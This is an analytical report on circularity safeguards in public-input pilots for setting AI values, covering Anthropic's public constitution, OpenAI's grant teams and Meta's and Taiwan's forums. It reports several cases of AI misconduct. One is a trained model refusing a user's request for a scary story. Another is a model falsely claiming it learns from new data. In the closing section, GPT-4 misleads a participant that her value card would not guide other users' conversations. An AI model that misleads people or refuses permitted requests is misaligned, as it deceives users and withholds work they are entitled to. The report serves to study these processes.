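# Safeguards against circularity in AI value-setting pilots, 2023 to 2025

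## What circularity is and where it can enter a value-setting process

Companies that build AI chatbots have to decide how the chatbots behave, including when to refuse a request, whether to take sides in politics and how human to sound. At first their own staff made nearly all of these decisions. Between 2023 and 2025 several organisations tried asking the public. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did so with a non-governmental organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI paid ten outside teams to try, Meta held discussions in nine countries, and Taiwan's digital ministry convened citizens online. Google DeepMind built an AI system that writes statements of common ground for small groups. Sorting thousands of opinions is a lot of work, and most of these projects gave some of it to software, often a language model, the kind of text-producing AI that chatbots run on.

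Suppose a company asks a thousand people how its chatbot should handle political questions, and each writes a paragraph. The staff don't have time to read them all, so they have the chatbot write a one-page summary and train its next version on that page. Of the thousand people, 400 wanted the chatbot to decline such questions, 350 wanted it to give the arguments on each side, and the rest wanted something else. The existing chatbot already tends to give both sides, and it summarises the responses as a public wish for "balanced answers". The next version then gives balanced answers that appear to have public support, but some of that apparent support came from the previous version's own tendency.

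Circularity occurs when an AI system or its developer influences the public input used to set the values of AI systems. It is usually partial. For example, the 350 people were real, and their views reached the model.

Taiwan came close to this case in 2023. That July, its government collected views on AI through Polis, an open-source platform where participants vote on one another's short statements and are grouped by how they vote. According to PDIS's *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a companion site offered AI-assisted summaries of the material, and the organisers planned to release the records as open data to help train language models suited to Taiwan. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said the government tuned its own model, TAIDE, with the hopes and fears of people at meetings in Taipei and Tainan. In a conversation transcribed by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs,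 Tang describes the training material as transcripts of those workshops. Using transcripts makes the process somewhat less circular, because they stay closer to people's own words than a machine's summary does.

### Where a mediator can act

A mediator is anything that comes between participants' words and the result. It may be a language model, a voting algorithm, a moderator or the organising team. A safeguard is any step that limits, exposes or tests the mediator's influence, whether or not the team called it that. Most teams never used the word "circularity", so a step's intended purpose can differ from its actual effect.

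A mediator can influence a process before anyone has spoken, by choosing the question. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for its grant programme, offered teams eight questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant may give medical advice. Teams could write their own questions, but the scope was still model behaviour, so a participant who thought OpenAI should build fewer models had no obvious place to say so. Organisers can hand over part of this choice. For Taiwan's 2023 workshops, a centre at National Chengchi University drew up six discussion points based partly on opinions people had already posted on Polis.

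Participants also need a briefing on the subject, and whoever writes it frames the choice. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for Meta's 2023 forum. The materials set out arguments for and against 38 proposals.

Circularity can also enter through seed statements, which organisers place in a process before participants add their own. These statements show participants what sort of answer counts. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the account of the Anthropic project, lists 21 seed statements, seven of them directly inspired by principles that Anthropic already used to train Claude. The team used seeds because participants in pilots without them were often confused and proposed things out of scope.

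Moderation determines which contributions are kept. The Anthropic project's researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a list of training principles cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. The decision is defensible, but it meant that a developer's team rejected a public demand. In a live discussion, moderation affects who speaks and when, but doesn't edit what they say. The Stanford software that ran Meta's small groups controlled the queue of speakers and prompted those who had stayed silent.

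At the drafting stage, a language model may write the text that people then judge. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine write group statements from participants' opinions and revise them in response to participants' critiques. Participants could object, but the wording they were objecting to came from the model.

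The result of selection depends heavily on the scoring rule, though this step looks more mechanical. In another invented example, two equal groups vote on two statements. The first statement wins 95 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other, while the second wins 60 per cent of each. The first has more total support, 65 per cent to 60. A bridging score ranks statements by their support across different groups. A simple version multiplies the groups' shares together, which gives 0.33 for the first statement and 0.36 for the second, so the second wins.

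Even if the earlier steps were careful, circularity can enter at two points after participants have finished. First, someone has to translate the result into a form that training can use. In the Anthropic project, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", one line in a constitution, which is a written list of principles used to train a language model. Second, something has to judge compliance. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model judges responses against the constitution, so in practice "respectful" means whatever that model treats as respectful. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the finished model kept to its principles.

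At any of these points the influence may come from an AI model or from the people running the process, and the remedies differ. In the Anthropic project, AI played almost no part in handling the public's statements before training began. Researchers moderated, merged duplicates and reworded statements by hand. Two or three people worked independently on the merging and settled disagreements by consensus. Huang and colleagues call the remaining room for choice "researcher degrees of freedom". The circularity there came mostly from the developer's side, so replacing a language model with a person would not have reduced it. Publishing the raw votes helps outsiders detect bias in the team, but it does little about a judging model that applies an odd definition of respect.

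A model's influence can also be hard to separate from its developer's, since the developer trains the model and often writes its instructions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using AI to support public discussion, but lists the concentration of power in those who control the systems as a risk. More recent designs give the model a larger role. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let AI agents argue on behalf of simulated people, and the choice of underlying model affected how far a person's view prevailed.

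### Distortion and persuasion

A mediator can distort people's views by misreporting them, or it can persuade people to change their views and then report the new ones accurately. The invented company's summary was a distortion because it left out the 400 people who wanted the chatbot to decline. If the chatbot had instead interviewed all thousand people beforehand and talked 200 of them out of that view, the summary could have been completely accurate, but the chatbot would still have influenced the result.

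A test for distortion can miss persuasion, and vice versa. Researchers can check for distortion by comparing the result with the raw record, or by asking participants whether they recognise their views in it. Asking participants is nearly useless for detecting persuasion, because people whose minds have changed will sincerely endorse the result. That requires people who were not exposed to the process, either a fresh sample or a control group. A fresh sample consists of new participants recruited to judge the result, while a control group answers the same surveys as the participants but skips the discussion. Meta's 2023 forum had a control group of 1,108 people. Chang and colleagues say its purpose was to show that any changes of opinion came from the event. The comparison also shows how much the event changed people's opinions, but not whether the arguments, the briefing or the automated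 moderator caused the change.

Not all persuasion is a fault, because deliberation exists to let people change their minds. A deliberative poll, the format behind Meta's forums and Taiwan's 2024 assembly, surveys a representative sample before and after it has studied and discussed an issue. The later answers are treated as better informed, but it is hard to know when that is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a user, Alice, whose AI assistant leads her towards eating badly without guilt. She endorses the influence afterwards, though she might have found it horrifying at the start. Someone has to decide whether her earlier or later view has authority, and the same is true for participants in a public forum.

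Some scholars doubt that there is an untouched opinion to protect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which how a question is asked changes the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. On this view, asking people for their opinion also influences it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further, arguing that a collective will does not exist independently of some procedure for representing it, and that every such procedure depends on design choices.

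If they are right, no safeguard can recover what the public "really" wanted before anyone asked. Pollsters and chairpersons shape answers too, but a pollster who words a question badly isn't writing the rules for pollsters. AI deserves special suspicion because, in a circular process, the party that shapes the answer is also the party whose conduct the answer will govern. That is a reason to limit and expose its influence even where nobody can eliminate it.

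### An invented illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how distortion and persuasion behave when a process repeats. Views about how freely a chatbot should discuss politics range from 0 to 100. The model starts at *m* = 50 and the public at *v* = 60. Each round, the mediator mixes the public's view with the model's own, so the new model is at 0.7*v* + 0.3*m*. The 0.3 weight on the model's own view is distortion. Meanwhile, people use the old model and move a tenth of the way towards its view, which is persuasion.

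| Round | Model | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 57 | 59 | 2 |
| 2 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 58.68 | 58.76 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 58.75 | 58.75 | 0 |

Each round, the model closes seven tenths of the gap and the public closes one tenth, leaving a fifth. If the gap starts at 10 points, the public moves by a tenth of 10 + 2 + 0.4 + …, or a tenth of 12.5, which is 1.25 points. Anyone who checked only whether the model and the public agreed would see them nearly agree by round three, but would miss that the public had moved an eighth of the way toward the model's original position.

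If the public never moves, the gap shrinks from 10 to 3, 0.9, 0.27 and on towards zero, and the model ends at 60. Repeated rounds remove the distortion, while a process that runs once stops at 57. Improving the summaries instead, while leaving the tenth of persuasion in place, does much less. Even with a perfect mediator, which makes the new model equal *v*, the public ends up 0.91 points from where it began, compared with 1.25 under the imperfect one.

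Repeated rounds give a good result because the 0.3 belongs to the model, which itself moves towards the public. If the 0.3 instead belongs to organisers with a fixed opinion at 50, and the public's opinion stays the same, the model ends up at 57 however often the process runs. If the public also drifts a tenth of the way towards the model each round, it eventually moves all the way to 50, passing the halfway mark after about 22 rounds. Real opinions do not sit on one scale or move by constant fractions, so these sums do not estimate the size of any actual effect.

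*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a related loop. An AI adviser and several people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person takes noisy measurements of it. The AI pools the people's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and the people give the AI's pooled belief a weight λ₂. Each person mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its belief already contains their own, and so counts the same evidence twice. With *N* agents in all, the group is certain to find the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and certain not to if it is larger. With a hundred people and one AI, the group therefore fails if both weights exceed 0.1.

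That theorem applies to questions with a factual answer, which "how freely should a chatbot discuss politics?" may not have. It also assumes endless daily use, whereas a pilot may last a weekend. But the mistake at the centre of the theorem is relevant to pilots too. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers train models on human preferences as if the models had played no part in forming them. They also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after OpenAI released new versions of its language model, GPT, though diversity rose in some cases. About 60 per cent of the participants in Meta's 2023 forum had used ChatGPT beforehand. No safeguard inside the forum could address any effect that use had already had on their opinions.

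### The five programmes

The programmes differ in how close they come to completing the circle. Anthropic trained a model on its public constitution. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend its grant experiments to be binding, at least for now; OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the results. Meta held forums on chatbots in 2023 and on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, in 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the 2024 forum. A further forum in November 2025 covered AI wearables, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

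The Habermas Machine's participants debated British social and political issues, and Taiwan's 2024 assembly debated false and misleading information online. Neither exercise set a model's values directly, but both belong in the comparison because they show mediators in use, in the Habermas Machine's case under experimental control. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* gives the assembly's attendance as 447 and in one place as 436; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* also gives 447. By Tang's account, TAIDE then combined the proposals from all 44 discussion rooms. If so, a model tuned on citizens' views in one exercise mediated citizens' views in the next.

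| Programme and organiser | Date | Question | Participants | Role of AI or other software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, Collective Intelligence Project) | 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | 1,002 US adults | Grouped voters; a model judged responses in training | Huang and colleagues |
| Democratic Inputs grants (OpenAI, ten teams) | 2023 to January 2024 | What rules should AI systems follow? | At least 500 required of each team | Varied: chat interfaces, transcription, synthesis | OpenAI and OpenAI |
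| Community Forum (Meta, Stanford) | October 2023 | What principles should guide chatbots' dealings with users? | 1,545 in four countries | Moderated small groups | Chang and colleagues |
| Community Forum (Meta, Stanford) | October 2024 | How should AI agents and users interact? | Nearly 900 in five countries | See the section on Meta | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Citizens' assembly (Taiwan's digital ministry, two universities) | 23 March 2024 | How should large platforms use AI to protect the integrity of information? | 447 | Managed speaking turns, made transcripts | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
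| Habermas Machine (Google DeepMind) | Published October 2024 | British social and political issues | 5,734 | Drafted and revised group statements | Tessler and colleagues |

### Counting the cost

The comparison measures what safeguards require in money, time and participant burden. Money covers what organisers spent, including grants and payments to participants. Time is the calendar time from the start of a process, or of a safeguard, to its result. Participant burden is the time and effort asked of each participant, such as minutes, votes, texts written or sessions attended. A process can cost organisers little money and still be burdensome if volunteers do the work.

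The figures are of three kinds, each labelled in the text. A published figure is one that the organisers or researchers printed, such as OpenAI's grant of $100,000 to each team. A derived figure is calculated from published ones. For example, ten such grants total $1 million, and a team that spent its whole grant on the minimum of 500 participants would have spent $200 per participant. A missing figure is neither published nor calculable from published figures, and is treated as unknown rather than zero. One such figure is the cost of the time OpenAI's staff spent supporting the teams, which is not given in either of its two announcements.

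Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, which doesn't match their totals. Their 38,252 votes, 1,002 participants and 1,127 statements work out at about 38 votes per person and 34 per statement, so 38 is the better measure of participants' workload.

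## Anthropic's public constitution: a documented process with open data

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published the votes, the code and a list of their judgement calls from their 2023 exercise with 1,002 US adults, so outsiders can check much of what they did. Anthropic's staff had written 58 principles for Claude before the public voted. This created a risk of circularity because those principles could shape the public's list, and to a small extent they did.

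### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues could not balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum could not track it. Each candidate answered two multiple-choice questions, one about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. The team added this screen because pilots without it had attracted spam.

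The two screening questions took only a few seconds to answer, but they excluded people who knew little about AI. The team assumed this would do little harm because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much lower bar than both reading about it and discussing it. The team also did not publish how many people the screen turned away. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following AI, some of whom had probably formed their views partly by using chatbots.

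In Polis, participants chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" for each statement. The team changed the software so that nobody could add a statement before casting 30 votes, or voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. On average, each participant cast about 38 votes and wrote roughly one statement. If each vote took ten seconds, voting would have taken a little over six minutes, but the team published no timings.

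CIP alone then moderated the 1,127 statements, cutting them to 275, according to Huang and colleagues' October 2023 post about the project. Anthropic's staff therefore did not decide which individual statements to keep. The post gives no reason for this arrangement, so the safeguard may have been unintentional. It was also incomplete, because the two organisations had chosen the moderation criteria together. One criterion excluded anything technically infeasible, which in practice included demands that Anthropic's training method could not meet. CIP's staff also co-led the project, so they were not independent of it.

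Neither the post nor the paper breaks down the 852 removed statements by reason. This matters because public input is lost when moderators delete a demand as irrelevant, but not when they delete a duplicate. Where they could, the moderators rewrote clumsy statements rather than delete them, which preserved more of the public's input but let them influence the wording.

The team ranked the surviving statements by a bridging score and took the highest-scoring ones until it had 95 separate ideas. Two people independently split the statements into ideas, and three independently merged the ideas that overlapped. This guards against one person's odd reading of a sentence, but it can't correct a bias that everyone on the project shares. It also takes two or three times the labour. The team didn't publish the hours spent or how often the readers disagreed.

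Merging reduced the influence of the ideas participants had repeated most, because the team gave every principle the same weight. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles, while one request that AI show no jealousy towards humans became a principle of its own. The reason for merging was that some people may have repeated an idea only because Polis had never shown them the earlier version. In the post, the team admits that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is unsure it made the right trade-off.

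Constitutional AI needs instructions for comparing two responses, so the team fitted the statements to the template "Choose the response that…" and tried to change little else. It had considered inserting each statement unchanged into a standard sentence, but preferred to stay close to the style of a constitution it knew would work in training. Even light editing changed the meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which after two rounds of rewording became a principle favouring the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced a ban on an act with a preference about how users perceive it. The template weakens every prohibition in a similar way, because the model has to choose one of the two responses even if both are bad.

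Huang and colleagues present the scoring rule, the independent readers and the light rewording as ways to limit their own subjective judgement. They also deliberately published the anonymised statements, the votes and the code, which lets outsiders rerun the selection with a different rule. The paper's appendix shows which statements went into each merged principle, but it contains at least one error. The table lists statements about asking for clarification beside the principle about accepting all types of people, so readers can't see what participants originally wrote for that principle.

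### How Polis selects statements

Anthropic had earlier worked with the Polis team on the opportunities and risks of adding language models to the platform, but the selection here used only older statistical methods. Polis treats each person's votes as a list of numbers. Principal components analysis finds the two dimensions along which voters differ most and uses them to place each person on a map. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups people who are close together on the map, which in this case produced two groups.

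The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which is the bridging score built into Polis. For a statement *s* and a set of groups *G*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over every group *g* in *G*

Here P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "Agree" on statement *s*. A "Pass / Unsure" vote does not count as agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a vote against the statement. Taking the highest-scoring statements until they covered 95 ideas produced a cut-off of 0.723. The examples below are invented, and the averages assume groups of equal size.

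| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Average | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Passes |
| 95% | 75% | 85% | 0.713 | Fails |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.720 | Fails |

The statements in the top and bottom rows have the same average support, but only the evenly supported one passes. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85 per cent in each to pass. A statement with less than 72.3 per cent support in either group fails, regardless of that group's size or the level of support in the other.

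*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how developers give AI systems their values, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That understates how much agreement the scoring rule requires, since a bare majority falls far short of the cut-off. The description is more accurate for minorities that do not form their own voting bloc, because Polis defines groups by how people vote, and a minority scattered across both clusters has no veto. Collective Dialogues, one of the projects that OpenAI funded, looked for agreement across demographic groups instead. Anthropic's team chose not to analyse its votes by demographic group, citing privacy and not wanting to claim to speak for anyone.

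The cut-off has three decimal places, which is more precision than the votes can support. If all 38,252 votes had fallen on the 275 surviving statements, each statement would have had about 139 votes, or 70 from each of two equal groups. At 86 per cent agreement, the GAC would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is nearly twice the gap between the top two rows of the table, so statements close to the cut-off passed or failed partly by chance.

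Group-aware consensus (GAC) takes very little computation, but selecting statements this way leaves the constitution without guidance on questions that divide the public. Participants voted on whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both statements failed because the groups did not agree on them. The constitution also has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the trade-off to the model.

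### Testing the seed statements

Seven of the 21 seed statements came from Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues argue that the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were likely to see many seeds. In a rough check of that claim, nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final principles, either almost unchanged or merged with participants' statements.

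| Seed statement, shortened | Final principle | From Anthropic's constitution? | Participants' statements merged with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | 31 | No | One |
| Don't say racist or sexist things | 60 | No | Two |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | 20 | Yes | None listed |
| Don't cause harm to the user or anyone else | 57 | No | One |
| Act on values of universal human equality | 65 | Yes | One |
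| Respect the human rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | 40 | Yes | None listed |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | 25 | Yes | None listed |
| Don't act in a way that might threaten humanity | 24 | Yes | One |
| Don't provide information without being very confident of it | 68 | No | None listed |

In one case the process was completely circular. The team turned a line from Anthropic's constitution, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive," into a seed statement. Participants approved the statement, and the team turned it back into a principle. The result, Principle 20 of the public constitution, has the same wording as the original line.

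In their post, Huang and colleagues cite the principle on human rights as an example of overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which prints the two lists together, uses the same example. But the principle takes its wording from a seed that came from Anthropic. Although the public agreed with it by a wide margin in both groups, they did not arrive at it independently, as a reader would take "overlap" to mean. The post's other example, a principle against misinformation and conspiracy theories, also resembles an Anthropic-derived seed, though that seed was not selected. A participant may have paraphrased it or thought of the idea alone.

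There is also good evidence in the team's favour. Nine of the 21 seeds (43 per cent) reappear, and a little under half of all statements passed the cut-off, so being a seed gave a statement no visible advantage. The team had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, two of them from Anthropic's constitution, and all eight failed, so participants were evidently willing to reject the organisers' statements. Participants had themselves written something similar to five of the nine seeds that reappear, so those ideas would probably have survived without the seeds.

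That leaves four of the 75 principles, about 5 per cent, with no participant's version in the merging table. Three of these came from Anthropic. This count may overstate the seeds' effect, because a participant could have written the same thing and had it deleted as a duplicate of the seed. But the list was capped at 95 ideas, so any idea that only a seed supplied displaced the next-best idea from a participant.

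Five of the seven Anthropic-derived seeds reappeared, compared with four of the other fourteen. With so few seeds, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Much of the gap also reflects the seeds' content, since six of the eight controversial seeds were among the other fourteen.

The published overlap between the constitutions is roughly 50 per cent of concepts. If that means half of the 75 principles, and all five returning Anthropic seeds are in that half, removing the seeds lowers the overlap to about 46 per cent. So the seeds explain little of the resemblance, and the team's claim holds up reasonably well for the constitution as a whole.

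People also learned from the seeds what a rule for a chatbot should sound like, and counting matches can't detect this subtler influence. The 30-vote minimum made it worse for the earliest participants, because the system held only 21 statements at first and the first person had to vote on every seed before writing anything. According to the Computational Democracy Project, which documents Polis, a standard data export includes each statement's author and each vote's time. If the released files keep those fields, outsiders could check whether early statements resemble the seeds more than late ones do. A better test would have split the same 1,002 people between two seed lists and compared the resulting constitutions, though fewer people would have judged each list's statements.

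### What Anthropic still decided

The cap of 95 ideas also came from Anthropic's constitution. Staff counted the distinct ideas in its 58 principles and took the same number from the public. They wanted the two models to be comparable, and they feared that their unmodified training method might fail on a list of very different length or density. The cap limited how many of the public's ideas would count, though it did not favour any particular opinion. The median statement scored 0.70, so lowering the cut-off from 0.723 to 0.70 would have let in half of the 275 statements. The team also considered keeping every statement and weighting it by its score, which would have removed the need for a cap.

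Anthropic also influenced the result through training. In Constitutional AI, the model writes two responses to a prompt from a database, and a second model, the grader, decides which response better fits a given principle. Many such decisions are used to train a preference model, a kind of reward model that learns from an AI's choices instead of the usual human ones. The main model then learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Participants' involvement ended before this process began, and nobody asked them whether the grader had understood their principles.

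The grader has the most freedom when a principle is vague, and a rule that rewards broad agreement produces many vague principles. The public constitution includes principles that favour the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" response and the "most acceptable" one. Almost anyone could agree to these, but they give a grader almost no guidance. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, cites earlier work finding that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones give finer control over its behaviour.

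Two sample conversations in Huang and colleagues' appendix show that a model trained on the public constitution can behave in ways voters probably didn't intend. One principle in that constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary were presumably not thinking of users who ask for scary stories.

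Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public constitution enthusiastically said yes and added that it grew smarter with more data. The other model correctly explained that it did not change with new experiences. The training seems to have rewarded the first model for sounding like a learner, even though the public constitution has several principles about truthfulness.

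The experiment's main control cannot detect bias in the grader. The team trained two models with the same data, settings, number of steps and random seed, changing only the constitution. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the constitution, which makes the comparison a strong test of whether public input had any effect. But both models also shared a grader. If the grader interprets respect oddly, both models learn that interpretation, and comparing them won't reveal it. To find such a bias, researchers would have to swap the grader or ask people to check its decisions.

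The shared prompt database was a further handicap, because some of the public's principles had little to do with the prompts in it. A model can't learn much from a principle about accessibility for disabled people if few prompts raise the subject. Huang and colleagues call the shared database "likely a mistake" and say they noticed the problem too late to fix it. Writing new prompts for the public constitution would have given its principles a fairer chance, but then nobody could have told whether the prompts or the principles had caused a difference.

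Anthropic also controlled how much influence the constitution had. Both models learned helpfulness from the same separate set of human judgements, and the constitution governed harmlessness. In early versions the harmlessness data dominated, and a user who typed "hey" got an apology for previous harmful responses. The team reduced the weight of that data until people found the models less annoying. The adjustment was sensible, but it shows that a developer can change a public constitution's influence without changing its text.

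### How the two models compared

The two models performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public constitution, 72.4 for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The publicly trained model showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard bias test. It was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at matching Americans' answers to political opinion surveys, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give a political opinion, which roughly fit its constitution's emphasis on impartiality.

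Their two accounts differ on harmlessness. In the post they report no significant differences, and Huang and colleagues repeated in a policy memo that December that people found the models equally helpful and harmless. The 2024 paper gives Elo scores of 0 for the model trained on the public constitution and 22 for the other, and calls the difference "only just statistically significant". Elo scores are ratings calculated from paired comparisons, and on the usual scale a 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 per cent of the time. The public constitution may therefore have made the model slightly less safe, which the earlier documents did not mention.

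None of these tests shows how closely a model follows a specific principle. *C3AI* still described that question as uninvestigated in February 2025. The Anthropic team had found that the model it trained on the public constitution tended to endorse the public's principles when asked about them, but this is weak evidence that the model follows them.

### The missing budget

Participants' pay, the total budget and staff time do not appear in the post, the paper, the memo or the announcement in which CIP called the result a success. The only published rate of pay is for the people who compared the finished models, who earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. They made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, but the time per comparison was not published, so the cost of this work can't be calculated. The published accounts also omit how long the voting stayed open.

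The team trained models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller and faster version of Claude, partly to stay within its computing budget. Applying the constitution would have taken one training run, but showing that it made a difference took two, because the controlled comparison required a second model.

The training also required scarce expertise. Huang and colleagues doubted that they could have trained their models without working closely with the original developers of Constitutional AI. A city council or charity could copy the Polis vote fairly easily, since the platform is open source and voting took each person only minutes. Copying the training would be much harder, so the council or charity would need a developer's cooperation at the stage where the developer has the most discretion.

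### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic used one of the public's principles in a released product. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the constitution for the Claude 3 models, announced in March 2024, gained a principle asking Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023. Roughly half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's list, which left dozens of others it could have added. It chose the one with the clearest measured benefit, since the publicly trained model had shown a particularly large drop in disability bias. That was a reasonable basis for choosing, but the participants had no say in which of their 75 principles would reach real users.

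In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list-format constitution with a long explanatory one, because it had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons for its values and can't rely on standalone rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and did not mention a public vote. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, counted fifteen outside contributors in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

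By the definition of circularity used here, this process is more circular than the one in 2023. Claude models helped write the text, and Claude uses it to produce training material for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. Claude therefore has a part in both drafting and judging. The public's role in 2023 was limited, but a representative sample voted on each statement and could reject it. Fifteen reviewers can give more considered advice than a thousand people voting for six minutes, but Anthropic decides whether to follow it.

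*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay published the week after the constitution came out, praises its thoughtfulness but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. Anthropic has since consulted more widely, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These participants came from chosen traditions and were not a sample of the public. The constitution is still used in training. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the constitution's values.

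## OpenAI's grant programme: case reports from eight small pilots

Anthropic's team did most of its mediating by hand, while the teams that OpenAI funded in the same year left far more of it to language models. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications across 113 countries, and each team received $100,000. Under the timetable in OpenAI's call, the teams had fourteen weeks between selection in July 2023 and a public report in October.

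The call's review criteria included how a team would keep moderators' biases from influencing the process, which is about as close as the programme came to naming circularity. OpenAI also encouraged teams to document their work in standard "process cards" and "run reports" so that the prototypes would be easier to combine. These documents also help outsiders see who or what handled participants' words at each step. Nearly all the projects used AI, for instance as a chat interface, transcriber or summariser. Each team could choose its own measures of success, so the results are hard to compare.

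Two grantees tested their methods more formally. Collective Dialogues had the public vote on rules drafted by GPT-4, and Generative Social Choice tried out a mathematical guarantee on new participants. The other eight mostly produced case reports, in which a team describes what it did and how participants reacted.

### A value card, from conversation to approval

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, thought people disagree more about slogans than about what they care about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial with 500 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Lowe worked at OpenAI, the funder, for most of the project.

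Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should take into account when answering, and turned the interview into a value card. A card has a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to pay attention to. The list should contain only things the person values for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and allows intimacy, but only intimacy would go on a card.

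Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant first answered that a girl considering an abortion should not have one, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. When GPT-4 asked for a personal experience, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She said she would have had an abortion then, but her faith had since matured and changed her mind. She felt she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. She said she now thought about how others would feel, and that reading the Bible gave her confidence in her decisions.

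After seven messages from a Christian participant, GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with the instruction "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." She replied "Yes exactly", but then objected that the card was right only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 answered that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but did not offer a narrower one. She refused again. GPT-4 then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value.

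GPT-4's reassurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* gives the aim as a single fine-tuned model, built from everyone's combined values, that would work across ideologies and cultures. Her card could therefore be used to guide ChatGPT's answers to other people, including Muslims and Buddhists, which she had twice refused to endorse.

Approval did catch an error here, because the participant noticed that the card was broader than what she meant. But the same model that had written the card also handled her complaint, and explained it away. Participants could in principle keep editing a card until they were satisfied. A rule that any unresolved objection goes to a person, or at least stays attached to the card, would have taken little effort and preserved what she said.

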